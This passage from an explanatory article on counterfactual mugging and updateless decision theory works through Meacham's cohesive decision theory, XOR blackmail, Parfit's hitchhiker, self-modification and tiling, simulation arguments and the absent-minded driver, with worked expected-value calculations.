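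A less accurate Omega also raises the minimum probability of heads that justifies paying, though not by much at these stakes. If Omega is right 90 percent of the time about both groups, d is 0.8 and h has to exceed 1/81. Paying can still be the better policy despite such large errors because the prize is a hundred times the price. If the prize were only $150, an agent facing a fair coin should pay only if Omega was right more than about 83 percent of the time.

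### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar rule soon afterwards in a journal article, *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). The article discusses whether a decision theory should escape blame for bad results that arise only when agents cannot commit themselves in advance. Under the rule, which Meacham offered as an example and called cohesive decision theory, agents do what they would have wanted to commit themselves to.

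The rule ranks what Meacham calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and a decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at the time. The value of a strategy is

CoEU(strategy) = sum over w of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w),

where w is a way the world might be, ic is the agent's initial credences and iu its initial utilities. The agent performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to the problem it now faces. Which function should count as the initial credences is a difficult question in its own right.

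Meacham answers the worry that his rule ignores evidence by arguing that new evidence changes the agent's credences, and therefore the decision problem it faces. The strategy may assign a different act to the new problem. Demski answered MacAskill's sandwich example in much the same way.

Meacham's theory differs from Dai's mainly in how an agent works out the consequences of its policy. Meacham allows two readings of the colon in his formula. The evidential version uses the probability of w given that the agent follows the strategy, while the causal version uses the probability that w would come about if the agent followed it. Dai's agent instead considers the logical consequences of its program's output.

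If Omega scanned the agent before the agent's strategy could affect the scan, the causal version treats the prediction as fixed and recommends refusing, while the evidential version recommends paying. Similarly, according to LessWrong, an agent asked to commit to paying after Omega has copied it, but before the coin result is known, will decline if it follows CDT and accept if it follows EDT. So setting aside the result of the toss is not always enough to make an agent pay. The agent also has to regard Omega's prediction as depending on its policy.

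*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a blackmail case to argue against choosing policies by their causal effects. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original program and could release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that chooses policies by their causal effects pays, because what it does now cannot affect what the researcher finds in the old program. An agent that follows UDT treats the researcher's calculation and its own choice as results of the same algorithm. It refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus.

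Meacham also offers a second version of his rule, for agents that are unsure what their initial credences were or whose values have changed. It uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences it might have had:

CoEU2(strategy) = sum over i of cr(ic_i) × [ sum over w of ic_i(w : strategy) × u(w) ].

Here cr(ic_i) is the agent's current probability that its initial credences were ic_i. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that it started out thinking heads and tails equally likely, and 30 percent sure that it started out certain of tails. On the evidential reading, paying a perfect predictor is worth 0.7 × $4,950 + 0.3 × (-$100) = $3,435. The agent pays even though this calculation relies only on its present state of mind. It uses its current credences to estimate which prior it had, but doesn't replace that prior with its present certainty of tails.

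People often asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He answered that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes its conclusion. If the question is why anyone should believe his rule, he said that the reason to believe a rule is that it gives intuitively correct answers. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help much with the mugging, because people's intuitions about the correct answer differ.

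Meacham admitted that his rule also has some counterintuitive results. In one, an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go despite that expectation. UDT 1.1 has the same weakness if the agent is liable to depart from its mapping, because it scores each mapping on the assumption that the agent will follow it.

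### A card game without Omega

The card game in *Embedded Agency* creates the same problem with two ordinary players, so these disagreements do not arise only because Omega is strange. Alice's card is equally likely to be high or low, and she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob states that the card is high. Bob's payoffs are set so that he does best by stating his probability honestly. He is in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, and they play only once.

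Alice has four policies, and if Bob correctly works out which one she has, her losses are as follows.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a high card | Loss with a low card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and always says one half. Under any other policy, he can tell which card she has. If Alice chooses by her current credences, she will show a low card, because that reduces her loss to zero. An updateless Alice keeps a low card hidden and loses 25 cents.

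*Embedded Agency* calls the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Holding a low card is like hearing "tails", because hiding the card costs Alice 25 cents, but if the card had been high, she would have lost only 25 cents instead of a dollar. Judged from the prior, the policy of hiding low cards gains her an expected 0.5 × $0.75 - 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.25 compared with showing them.

In the mugging, the agent should refuse if the prior probability of heads is low enough, but in the card game, never showing the card is the better policy however unlikely a high card may be. Let h be the prior probability of a high card. If Alice never shows her card, she always loses h² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, so her expected loss is h dollars, which is more than h² for every h between 0 and 1.

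What Alice can't do without is a Bob who understands her. Suppose he works out her policy with probability k, and otherwise assumes that she never shows her cards. Showing only low cards then has an expected loss of

0.5 × [k × $1 + (1 - k) × $0.25],

which is less than 25 cents if k is below one third. With a poor judge of character, Alice does better to show her low cards and hope that Bob doesn't realise what a hidden card means.

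### XOR blackmail

An updateless agent does not always pay when a predictor asks for money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case, now usually called XOR blackmail, in which an updateless agent refuses to pay but an updateful agent that follows EDT pays.

An artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance that a scandal will force out the chief executive of a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts perfectly how the agent would respond to a message. The researcher sends the message if exactly one of two things is true: there will be a scandal, or the agent would pay on receiving the message. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The message explains all this and asks for $100 million.

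When the message arrives, a follower of EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying would be better news, so it pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and the choice looks very different when judged from the prior.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
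| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | No message, loses nothing | Message comes, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Refusing is better by $99.6 million. The parts of the sum can't be maximized separately here because the agent's policy affects how often it gets the message. An agent that pays gets it 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for one that refuses.

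Among agents who receive the message, those who pay lose less than those who refuse, as a defender of EDT could point out. An updateful agent makes this comparison once it has read the message. But the comparison leaves out the 99.6 percent of refusers who never hear from the researcher and lose nothing. Similarly, among agents who hear "tails" from Omega, refusers are $100 better off than payers, but among all agents who might face the toss, payers do far better on average.

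But a follower of CDT refuses to pay the researcher without adopting a prior, because even after reading the message, it believes that paying cannot affect whether there is a scandal. XOR blackmail is therefore a problem for people who combine EDT with current credences, and they could solve it by giving up either one. In the mugging, switching from EDT to CDT doesn't help, because an agent certain of tails refuses under both.

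## Whether a commitment one would have made is a reason to pay

An agent that is certain of tails will pay Omega only if it has a reason to keep ranking its policies by a prior that gave heads an even chance. The reason most often suggested is that the agent would have promised to pay if asked beforehand.

### Binding oneself in advance

To precommit is to fix a later choice ahead of time, for example by signing a contract that makes it expensive to back out. Applied to the mugging, the argument goes like this:

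1. If you had known about Omega's game before the toss, you would have bound yourself to pay on tails.
2. You should do what you would have bound yourself to do.
3. So you should pay.

The first premise holds for most agents, although a follower of CDT would bind itself only if Omega had not yet made its prediction. The second premise is weak because you did not bind yourself and never had the chance. Someone who had signed such a contract would have a good reason to pay, since refusing Omega would lose them money. That reason doesn't extend to someone who would have signed but didn't, because they lose nothing under the contract by refusing.

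Newcomb's problem can make the second premise seem more plausible than it is. People who act as if they had committed to taking one box usually find the million in it, so it doesn't matter that they never actually made the commitment. In counterfactual mugging, people who act as if they had made no commitment keep their $100, and nothing they learn later shows that they were wrong about their situation.

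Nesov's agent made no resolution to pay before learning how the coin landed, but some people may have made one. Someone who reads about the puzzle today could resolve to pay in every case of this kind, including those where Omega tossed the coin years ago. If Omega turns up next week, that person can pay because they actually resolved to before they heard the result.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the argument from precommitment more tempting. You are stranded in a desert without money. A driver offers to take you to town if you will pay him $100 when you get there. He is very good at telling whether people will keep their word, you cannot sign a contract, and you will never see him again.

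Once the agent is in town, paying costs it $100 and brings it nothing. An updateful agent that cares only about itself would therefore refuse, whether it follows CDT or EDT. The driver can predict this and leaves the agent in the desert.

This matters even if he is an imperfect judge. Suppose you value your life at $1 million and he judges correctly 51 percent of the time, both for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't. A plan to pay is worth 0.51 × $999,900 = $509,949, while a plan to refuse is worth 0.49 × $1,000,000 = $490,000.

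An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best earlier. The updateful hitchhiker is not, because in the desert it judges that the best plan includes paying, and in town it abandons that plan. Nesov's agent had no earlier plan, so calling it inconsistent requires comparing its refusal with a plan it would have made, which assumes the second premise.

The hitchhiker who pays also gets something for the money. If the driver's predictions are always right, everyone who reaches town pays, and they are alive because the driver predicted they would. Omega gives no prize when it asks for payment, so the person who pays has received nothing and never will. One can therefore think that the hitchhiker should pay and still see no reason to pay Omega.

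### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

A defender of updateful theories can say that the hitchhiker's real problem is the lack of a contract. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view of a related group of cases, arguing that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no fault in the agents. Meacham generalizes their view into the Binding Principle, which holds that if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

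One of their cases is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose ten units. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts every piece and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

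Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use "binding" to mean having an extra option that takes the agent straight to wherever a course of action would have led. Meacham distinguishes this from the willpower to carry out one's plans. Willpower alone would not help an agent that follows standard decision theory, because such an agent cannot carry out a plan that the theory forbids.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem from one that can't. He compares the principle to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, where a man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo and will die if Death has correctly predicted which. As soon as he leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. If he can choose with a random device that Death cannot predict, the difficulty goes away and he has an even chance of surviving. But this is little help in deciding what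 he should do without the device. Similarly, pointing out that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't help her if she can't.

Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that no decision theory could be blamed for a disaster if every theory led agents who can't bind themselves to it. But this excuse fails because his own cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop in time.

Even if the Binding Principle were true, it would not protect every updateful theory in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that follows CDT would not bind itself once Omega has made its prediction. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born.

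His objection to the principle is convincing in Eve's case, but it gives less support for paying Omega than it first appears to. Eve ends up worse off from every point of view, including her own once Satan has finished. An agent that refuses Omega after tails ends up $100 better off than one that pays, and its refusal looks bad only from before the toss. Someone who judges by current credences can therefore reject the Binding Principle and still refuse to pay, because they don't think refusing needs an excuse.

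### Rewriting oneself

Another argument relies only on what an updateful agent would itself choose. Suppose the agent expects to meet Omega tomorrow and can rewrite its decision procedure today. By its current credences, becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950 and not changing is worth nothing, so it rewrites itself. According to the argument, a theory cannot be right if following it requires replacing it, so the agent should have been updateless all along.

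A commenter under Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued more bluntly that an agent following ordinary expected utility theory would already accept the rewrite, so there is little point in studying theories that an AI would not keep for long.

CDT and EDT both fail to recommend themselves in some cases, even to agents that update normally, expect their values to stay the same and expect to follow the theory. Meacham retells a betting case from Arntzenius that shows how EDT can go wrong. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it.

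A follower of EDT who hears "you will win" prefers to win $2, and one who hears "you will lose" prefers to lose only $1. Either way, it bets on the Red Sox, so it can expect to lose $7 over the series. Someone who always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7. Before the announcements begin, a follower of EDT would choose to commit to always betting on the Yankees.

But an agent that rewrites itself uses its current credences to choose its successor. Suppose Omega has just reported tails and asked for $100, and the agent also expects a separate mugging tomorrow, in which Omega will base its prediction on that successor.

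| Successor | Today's mugging | Tomorrow's mugging | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both times | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pays whenever asked | -$100 | $4,950 | $4,850 |
| Refuses today, pays from tomorrow | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |

The agent chooses the last successor. It makes itself updateless about results it has yet to learn, but keeps its $100 today because it already knows today's result. The date of the toss doesn't matter. If Omega tossed a coin a year ago and will reveal the result tomorrow, the agent still gives heads an even chance and still wants its successor to pay.

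A supporter of paying could reply that the agent refuses only a limited number of muggings before it rewrites itself, much as any learner makes some early mistakes. That reply is reasonable for an agent that will meet Omega many times, but Nesov's agent meets Omega only once, so no later muggings follow the supposed mistake.

### Whether updateless agents would keep their theory

The argument from rewriting also assumes that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves. If they too would do so, the argument would count against both sides. LessWrong writers on this topic call a property of an agent "tiling" if the agent does not want to change it over time. For years, they had only conjectured that UDT tiles.

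Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched what they believed to be the first proofs. Their result for UDT 1.1, the version that ranks whole policies, is short. Take any policy that includes rewriting oneself. There is another policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting, in which the agent simply does what the rewritten agent would have done. Now assume that the agent's prior expectation of utility depends only on this behaviour:

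EU(policy with rewriting) = EU(same behaviour without rewriting).

So no policy with self-rewriting can be strictly better than every policy without it. The agent may be indifferent to rewriting itself, but it never has a positive reason to do so.

The assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, rules out an environment that punishes agents for how they reach their decisions. Without something like it, a predictor could fine every agent that had not rewritten itself. They still find the theorem unsatisfying, because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation. No realistic agent could do that, and it leaves no later self whose judgement the earlier self has to trust.

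UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it chooses one response at a time. To prove that it tiles, they had to assume that its separate responses never get stuck in a pattern that is worse overall, an assumption they describe as bold and unjustifiable. Outside these conditions, it is still a conjecture that updateless agents would keep their theory.

There is also a possible counterexample in Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* Alice and Bob each build a machine to play a game for them. A machine can pay $1 to send $10 to the other player. Each can build either a machine that never pays or an updateless machine that follows EDT from its builder's prior. If both build updateless machines, the two machines would almost certainly make the same choice. Nobody can observe or predict what anyone else does.

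Alice follows EDT. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will build the updateless machine. She also thinks her own choice of machine is no evidence about his choice or about what his machine will do. If she builds the updateless machine, it will calculate that if it pays, any similar machine probably pays too. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10 - $1 = $4, and refusing is worth about nothing, so the machine pays.

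But Alice expects to receive $5 on average from Bob's side whichever machine she builds. An updateless machine would spend $1 of that and a machine that never pays would spend none, so she builds the one that never pays. Finnveden concludes that a follower of EDT would want its successor to act on the correlations that held for the original choice and ignore any new correlations of the successor's own.

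The same reasoning is also a problem for agents that are already updateless. An agent's decision about whether to leave its successor unchanged is separate from its successor's own decision, and the two may be correlated with what different people do. If only the successor's decision is correlated with what Bob's machine does, the earlier agent sees cooperation as a waste of $1 and has a reason to rewrite its successor.

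This case violates Policy Fairness. A machine that chooses to refuse gives evidence that Bob's machine refuses, while a machine built to refuse gives no such evidence, even though the two behave alike. The theorem can be restored by assuming that a decision to build an agent that refuses has the same correlations as that agent's own decision to refuse. This is a large assumption, because someone who programs a machine today probably decides much as other people do, while a machine deciding for itself a thousand years later may have more in common with other machines.

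None of this gives an updateless agent a reason to stop paying Omega, whose predictions account for rewriting. But it means we can't conclude that UDT is generally better than its rivals just because they would replace themselves.

### The symmetric mugging

A version of the mugging usually called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is meant to show that refusing can be bad however the coin lands. Omega tosses the coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 either way. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

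| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | -$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | -$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands, and an agent that never pays gets nothing, so we can compare them without an average or a prior. An agent that refuses because the other side of the coin "isn't real" ends up poorer in the branch that is real. On this argument, an agent should take account of what it would have done in branches it knows did not occur.

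An agent that evaluates whole policies still gets this wrong if it ranks them by its current credences. Once it knows that the coin landed heads, it ranks "pay only on tails" highest, because that policy brings $10,000, and on tails it likewise prefers "pay only on heads". It therefore refuses each time and gets nothing. If it ranks policies by a prior instead, always paying is best as long as heads and tails each have a probability of at least about 1 percent under that prior.

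An updateful follower of EDT can also pay, though, without setting aside anything it knows. Knowing that the coin landed heads does not tell it what it would have done on tails, and its present choice may be good evidence about that. Let a be the probability that it would have paid on the other side given that it pays now, and b the probability given that it refuses now. Paying is better if

$10,000 × a - $100 > $10,000 × b,

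which means that a must exceed b by more than one percentage point. Most agents would expect to treat heads and tails alike, so a will be far higher than b. The $10,000 goes to the agent that is deciding, just as the million does in Newcomb's problem.

Making the two sides less alike, for instance by charging $200 on tails, can weaken the correlation. An agent might then doubt that paying on heads is much evidence of what it would do on tails. But to pay on tails, it still needs to think the reward only two percentage points more likely if it pays than if it refuses. If it is sure that the two choices are independent, it refuses and gets nothing, while an updateless agent gets $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. A follower of CDT refuses in every version, because Omega has already made its prediction.

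So the symmetric mugging counts against CDT, and against updateful agents that see no connection between their choices on heads and on tails. It also refutes the claim that branches known to be false can never matter to a decision. It doesn't show that an agent should discount its evidence, because a follower of EDT can pay here and refuse in Nesov's version, where paying is no evidence that it will receive any money.

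The example does point to an advantage of being updateless. If an agent's results depend only on its policy, no other agent can do better than an updateless agent in every branch, a guarantee that updateful agents lack. A policy that did better in every branch would rank higher on any prior, so the updateless agent would already be following it.

### Who receives the gain

Demski's distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* helps to sort these cases by who gains when an agent chooses from an earlier standpoint. In what he calls all-upside cases, the agent that makes the choice gains, while in mixed-upside cases the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

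His example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee at least this much and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that sets the calculation aside and takes only the opaque box finds $1 million in it. Parfit's hitchhiker and the symmetric mugging are also all-upside cases, since only an agent that pays gets the ride or the $9,900.

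Demski uses counterfactual mugging as an example of a mixed-upside case. Whether paying is a good policy depends entirely on the prior, and Demski calls the claim that paying has a higher expected value "quite subjective".

A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. An agent that takes both boxes and finds one empty is a different possible self from one that takes a single box and finds it full. On this view, the cases differ because in Agent Simulates Predictor the agent's choice can make its present situation impossible, while in the mugging the agent hears "tails" whatever it would do. The reply accepted this and restated the distinction. Choosing well in an all-upside case rules out some possible worlds in favour of definitely better ones, while in a mixed-upside case it trades some worlds against others in a gamble.

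This matters for the arguments from precommitment and self-modification, because their most persuasive examples are all-upside. Demski notes that a theory can handle all those cases correctly and still recommend refusing in the mugging, and suggests that the two kinds of case may need separate mechanisms. Someone convinced by the hitchhiker case therefore needs a further argument for paying Omega.

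### Whether each side assumes what it has to prove

A further argument for paying is that payers do better on average. A refuser can object that this is circular, because the average of $4,950 gives half the weight to what would have happened on heads, and the dispute is about whether an agent should give that any weight.

A payer can make the same complaint in reverse. A refuser who says that heads is irrelevant because the coin landed tails is applying current credences, and the dispute is about whether to apply them. Meacham makes the same kind of charge when he replies that critics of his rule define "reasonable" in terms of current credences. A follower of EDT can also ask which theory would do best in the situation it now faces and find that EDT would, but any theory can pass a test that uses its own standard.

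Some defenders of paying try to avoid the circularity by appealing to the purpose of decision theory, which people study in advance to guide later choices. Someone reading about the mugging has not heard any result from Omega, so even by that reader's current credences, the best rule to adopt is to pay. The argument derives an updateless rule from updateful premises, so it doesn't seem to assume its conclusion.

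This argument shows that an updateful reader should want to become someone who pays in future. But like the argument from rewriting, it doesn't address someone who first thinks about the question after Omega has asked for the money. If decision theory is by definition advice given in advance, it doesn't cover that person's question, but they still have to decide what to do.

Payers can also appeal to a kind of stability. It is normal to plan a trip to the shop and change the plan on learning that the shop is closed. It would be strange to decide to go even if the shop is closed, and then turn back on learning that it is. Yet an updateful agent seems to do this, because before the toss it wants to pay if it hears "tails", but once it hears "tails" it no longer wants to.

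The refuser's best answer is that it always believed both that being bound to pay would be worth $4,950 and that an unbound agent that heard "tails" should refuse. Hearing the result changes neither opinion, so the refuser doesn't contradict itself, but it still has to accept that it would have preferred to be a different kind of agent.

Intuitions also conflict when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega asks to cut off your hand on tails, and would have saved your life on heads if it had predicted that you would agree. Many people who would pay $100 would want to keep the hand. Others may think of a friend who would risk serious harm to save them, trusting them to do the same, and feel that they should honour such an arrangement even when it goes against them. But that intuition may rest on loyalty to a real person, and the heads branch contains nobody to be loyal to.

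### Caring about the self that never was

Perhaps the two sides disagree about values. Demski and colleagues suggest that one can think of UDT as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. An agent following UDT gives up a little in one branch because another possible self gains more, much as a utilitarian might accept a small loss so that a stranger can gain a lot.

It is easy to put this in numbers. Suppose an agent is certain of tails but gives each dollar its counterpart would have received on heads a weight of w, compared with a dollar of its own. It should pay if

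w × $10,000 > $100,

or whenever w is greater than 0.01. A refuser has a w of zero. An agent that ranks policies by a prior acts as though w were h / (1 - h), where h is the prior probability of heads. With a fair coin, that makes w equal to 1, so the agent cares as much about its counterpart as about itself.

On this reading, someone who doesn't care about their counterfactual selves can rationally refuse, and someone who cares a good deal about them can rationally pay. The circularity disappears because each side is following its own values. This reading also explains why people find some of UDT's advice so odd. An agent that follows UDT assigns utility to complete histories, so it lacks the special concern for its own branch that most people seem to have.

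Critics of paying ask why anyone should care about a self that doesn't exist. An agent could care about this counterpart, but we can equally imagine one that doesn't, and Nesov's conditions come close to describing such an agent. If paying depends on caring, that agent has no reason to pay, and the argument for an updateless theory of rational choice becomes an argument for having a particular preference.

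Payers have a reason to resist the reading as well. Before the toss, an ordinary self-interested agent gives equal weight to what it will receive on heads and on tails. If those weights express how much it cares, hearing "tails" makes it stop caring about one of its possible selves, and it is odd for learning a plain fact to do that. The refuser will say that only the agent's probabilities changed, not its values. The agent's choice in the mugging cannot show which description is right, because the calculation uses only the product of probability and concern. An agent that is certain of tails but cares fully about its other self pays the same amount as an agent with an even prior and ordinary self-interest.

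An agent that can't decide which side is right might still pay. If it thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that gains on heads should count fully, it could value them at $10,000 / 50 = $200, which is more than the $100 Omega asks for. This assumes that the agent can compare the stakes under the two views, and a 1 in 50 chance is enough only because the prize is so large. With a prize of $150, the agent would have to be more than two-thirds confident that gains on heads should count.

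## Updating agents that pay because they may be the simulation

An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega because the request for $100 makes it certain the coin landed tails. But when the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if asked, and one way is to simulate the agent in detail and ask the simulation. If the simulation is conscious and its experience matches the real agent's, someone who hears the request can't tell whether they are the real agent on tails or the simulation on heads.

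### What the request reveals

Suppose that Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Exactly one version of the agent hears the request in either case, so an agent that hears it should think itself equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is the simulation, paying leads Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If it is real, paying costs $100. An agent that cares about the real agent's money as though it were its own therefore values paying at

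0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. Paying has the same value under the prior, but this agent has updated on everything it knows and still gives heads an even chance. A CDT agent pays just as an EDT agent does, because a payment inside the simulation causes Omega to hand over the prize.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that is equally likely to be real or simulated has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 - 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 from taking one box. The agent affects only one of the prediction and the real choice, and doesn't know which, whereas in Dai's reasoning a single output of the agent's program settles both.

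Neal gets a similar result for a predictor that simulates people's thoughts in detail. In his example, the participant also bets on whether the prediction was right. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was right has an expected payoff close to 125, while the other three strategies are worth about 75, 25 and -25. A CDT agent that expects its simulated counterpart to choose the best strategy has no reason to choose differently.

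An agent may not know how Omega makes its predictions, so let s be the probability that Omega uses a conscious simulation. The agent then hears the request as a simulation with probability 0.5 × s and as the real agent with probability 0.5, so its credence that it is the simulation should be s / (1 + s). At Nesov's stakes, paying is better if s is greater than 1 percent.

### The absent-minded driver

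In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied a related problem that has no predictor. A driver is on a road with two intersections that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first intersection is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

If he can't choose at random, his best plan is to continue at every intersection, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he knows this plan takes him through both, so he might think he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving would then be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. Yet if he expected to leave at every intersection, he would know he was at the first, where leaving is worth 0.

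He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4 × p × (1 - p) + 1 × p² = 4p - 3p².

The slope of this function is 4 - 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is then 8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that this kind of forgetfulness can make random choices necessary.

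The driver's estimate of his location determines whether he still wants to follow this plan once he is on the road. Philosophers discuss such estimates using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember earlier awakenings. A "halfer" thinks she should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she knew she would wake in any case. A "thirder" says 1/3, because on average one awakening in three follows heads.

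Generalised Thirding extends the second answer to other problems. The probability of being in a given situation is

P(situation) = expected number of times it occurs / expected number of times any of the situations occurs.

A driver who continues two times in three always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3. A thirder therefore thinks he is at the first with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he follows CDT, he considers changing only the choice in front of him and assumes he will keep to the plan at the other intersection. Continuing from the first intersection is worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2, so his options are worth

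- continuing: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5
- leaving: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.

He has no reason to depart from the plan. A halfer, however, gives a one-third chance to a trip with one intersection and a two-thirds chance to a trip with two. He splits the two-thirds equally between the two intersections, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3. He then expects 5/3 from continuing and 4/3 from exiting, so he prefers to continue. He settles on a plan only when p reaches about 0.74.

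A follower of EDT treats his choice as evidence of what he does at both intersections. If he is a halfer, reaching an intersection tells him nothing new, and he maximises 4p - 3p² as before. A thirder gives double weight to trips on which he makes two choices, so he leaves too often.

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 | p = 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | p = 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 |

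CDT agrees with the best plan when combined with thirding, and EDT when combined with halfing, so neither way of estimating one's location works for both theories. In the mugging, thirders and halfers agree as long as Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, because the agent never hears the request twice in one branch.

### How far the method extends

The driver's two choices come from the same person, as do the choices of a real agent and an exact simulation. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in every problem of this kind, a thirder who follows CDT can accept the policy that is best beforehand. Cooper and colleagues asked whether the result also holds for predictors and other people whose behaviour only resembles the agent's.

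In this setting, the agent chooses one policy, which may be random. The world then passes through a series of situations. In each one, an actor such as the agent, a predictor or another person chooses an act, and the chance of a given act is a function F of the agent's policy. If the agent cooperates with probability p, an exact copy does too, so F(p) = p. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

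The agent can think of this predictor as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and running a simulation on tails. A thirder then thinks it is the simulation with probability 1/3, and a halfer with probability 1/4. If they follow CDT, both take one box. They would disagree only if the predictor's accuracy were between about 50.05 and 50.1 percent, where the thirder would correctly take one box and the halfer would take both.

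A policy is "ratifiable" if a follower of CDT who expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. Cooper and colleagues proved that if a finite number of simulations can reproduce every F, a policy is ratifiable for a thirder exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's expected utility, as calculated beforehand. The best policy always meets this condition, but worse policies can meet it too.

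They give an example with two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora makes the decision twice, with no memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² - (4/3)p³.

This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times in six. Three simulations for each of two decisions makes six, so Dorothea should believe with probability 6/7 that she is a simulation. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is ratifiable and has an expected utility of 2.19. Never cooperating is also ratifiable, with an expected utility of 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is ratifiable too, although it is her worst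 possible policy, with an expected utility of 1.68.

The same thing can happen in the mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers $100 on heads, so that paying loses 50 cents on average. On heads, it runs two simulations and gives the prize only if both pay. A thirder who hears the request thinks it is in a simulation with probability 2/3. If it is a CDT agent and expects its counterparts to pay, it values paying at (2/3) × $100 - (1/3) × $101 = $33, so it pays. If it expects them to refuse, it also refuses, because paying alone would achieve nothing in a simulation. The argument therefore allows a CDT agent to choose the better policy, which is to refuse, but does not ensure that it will.

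Finding the best policy can also be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports that telling whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short by a small margin is NP-complete, and so probably impractical in large problems. Ratifiable policies are easier to search for, so settling for one is tempting.

### Credences without simulations

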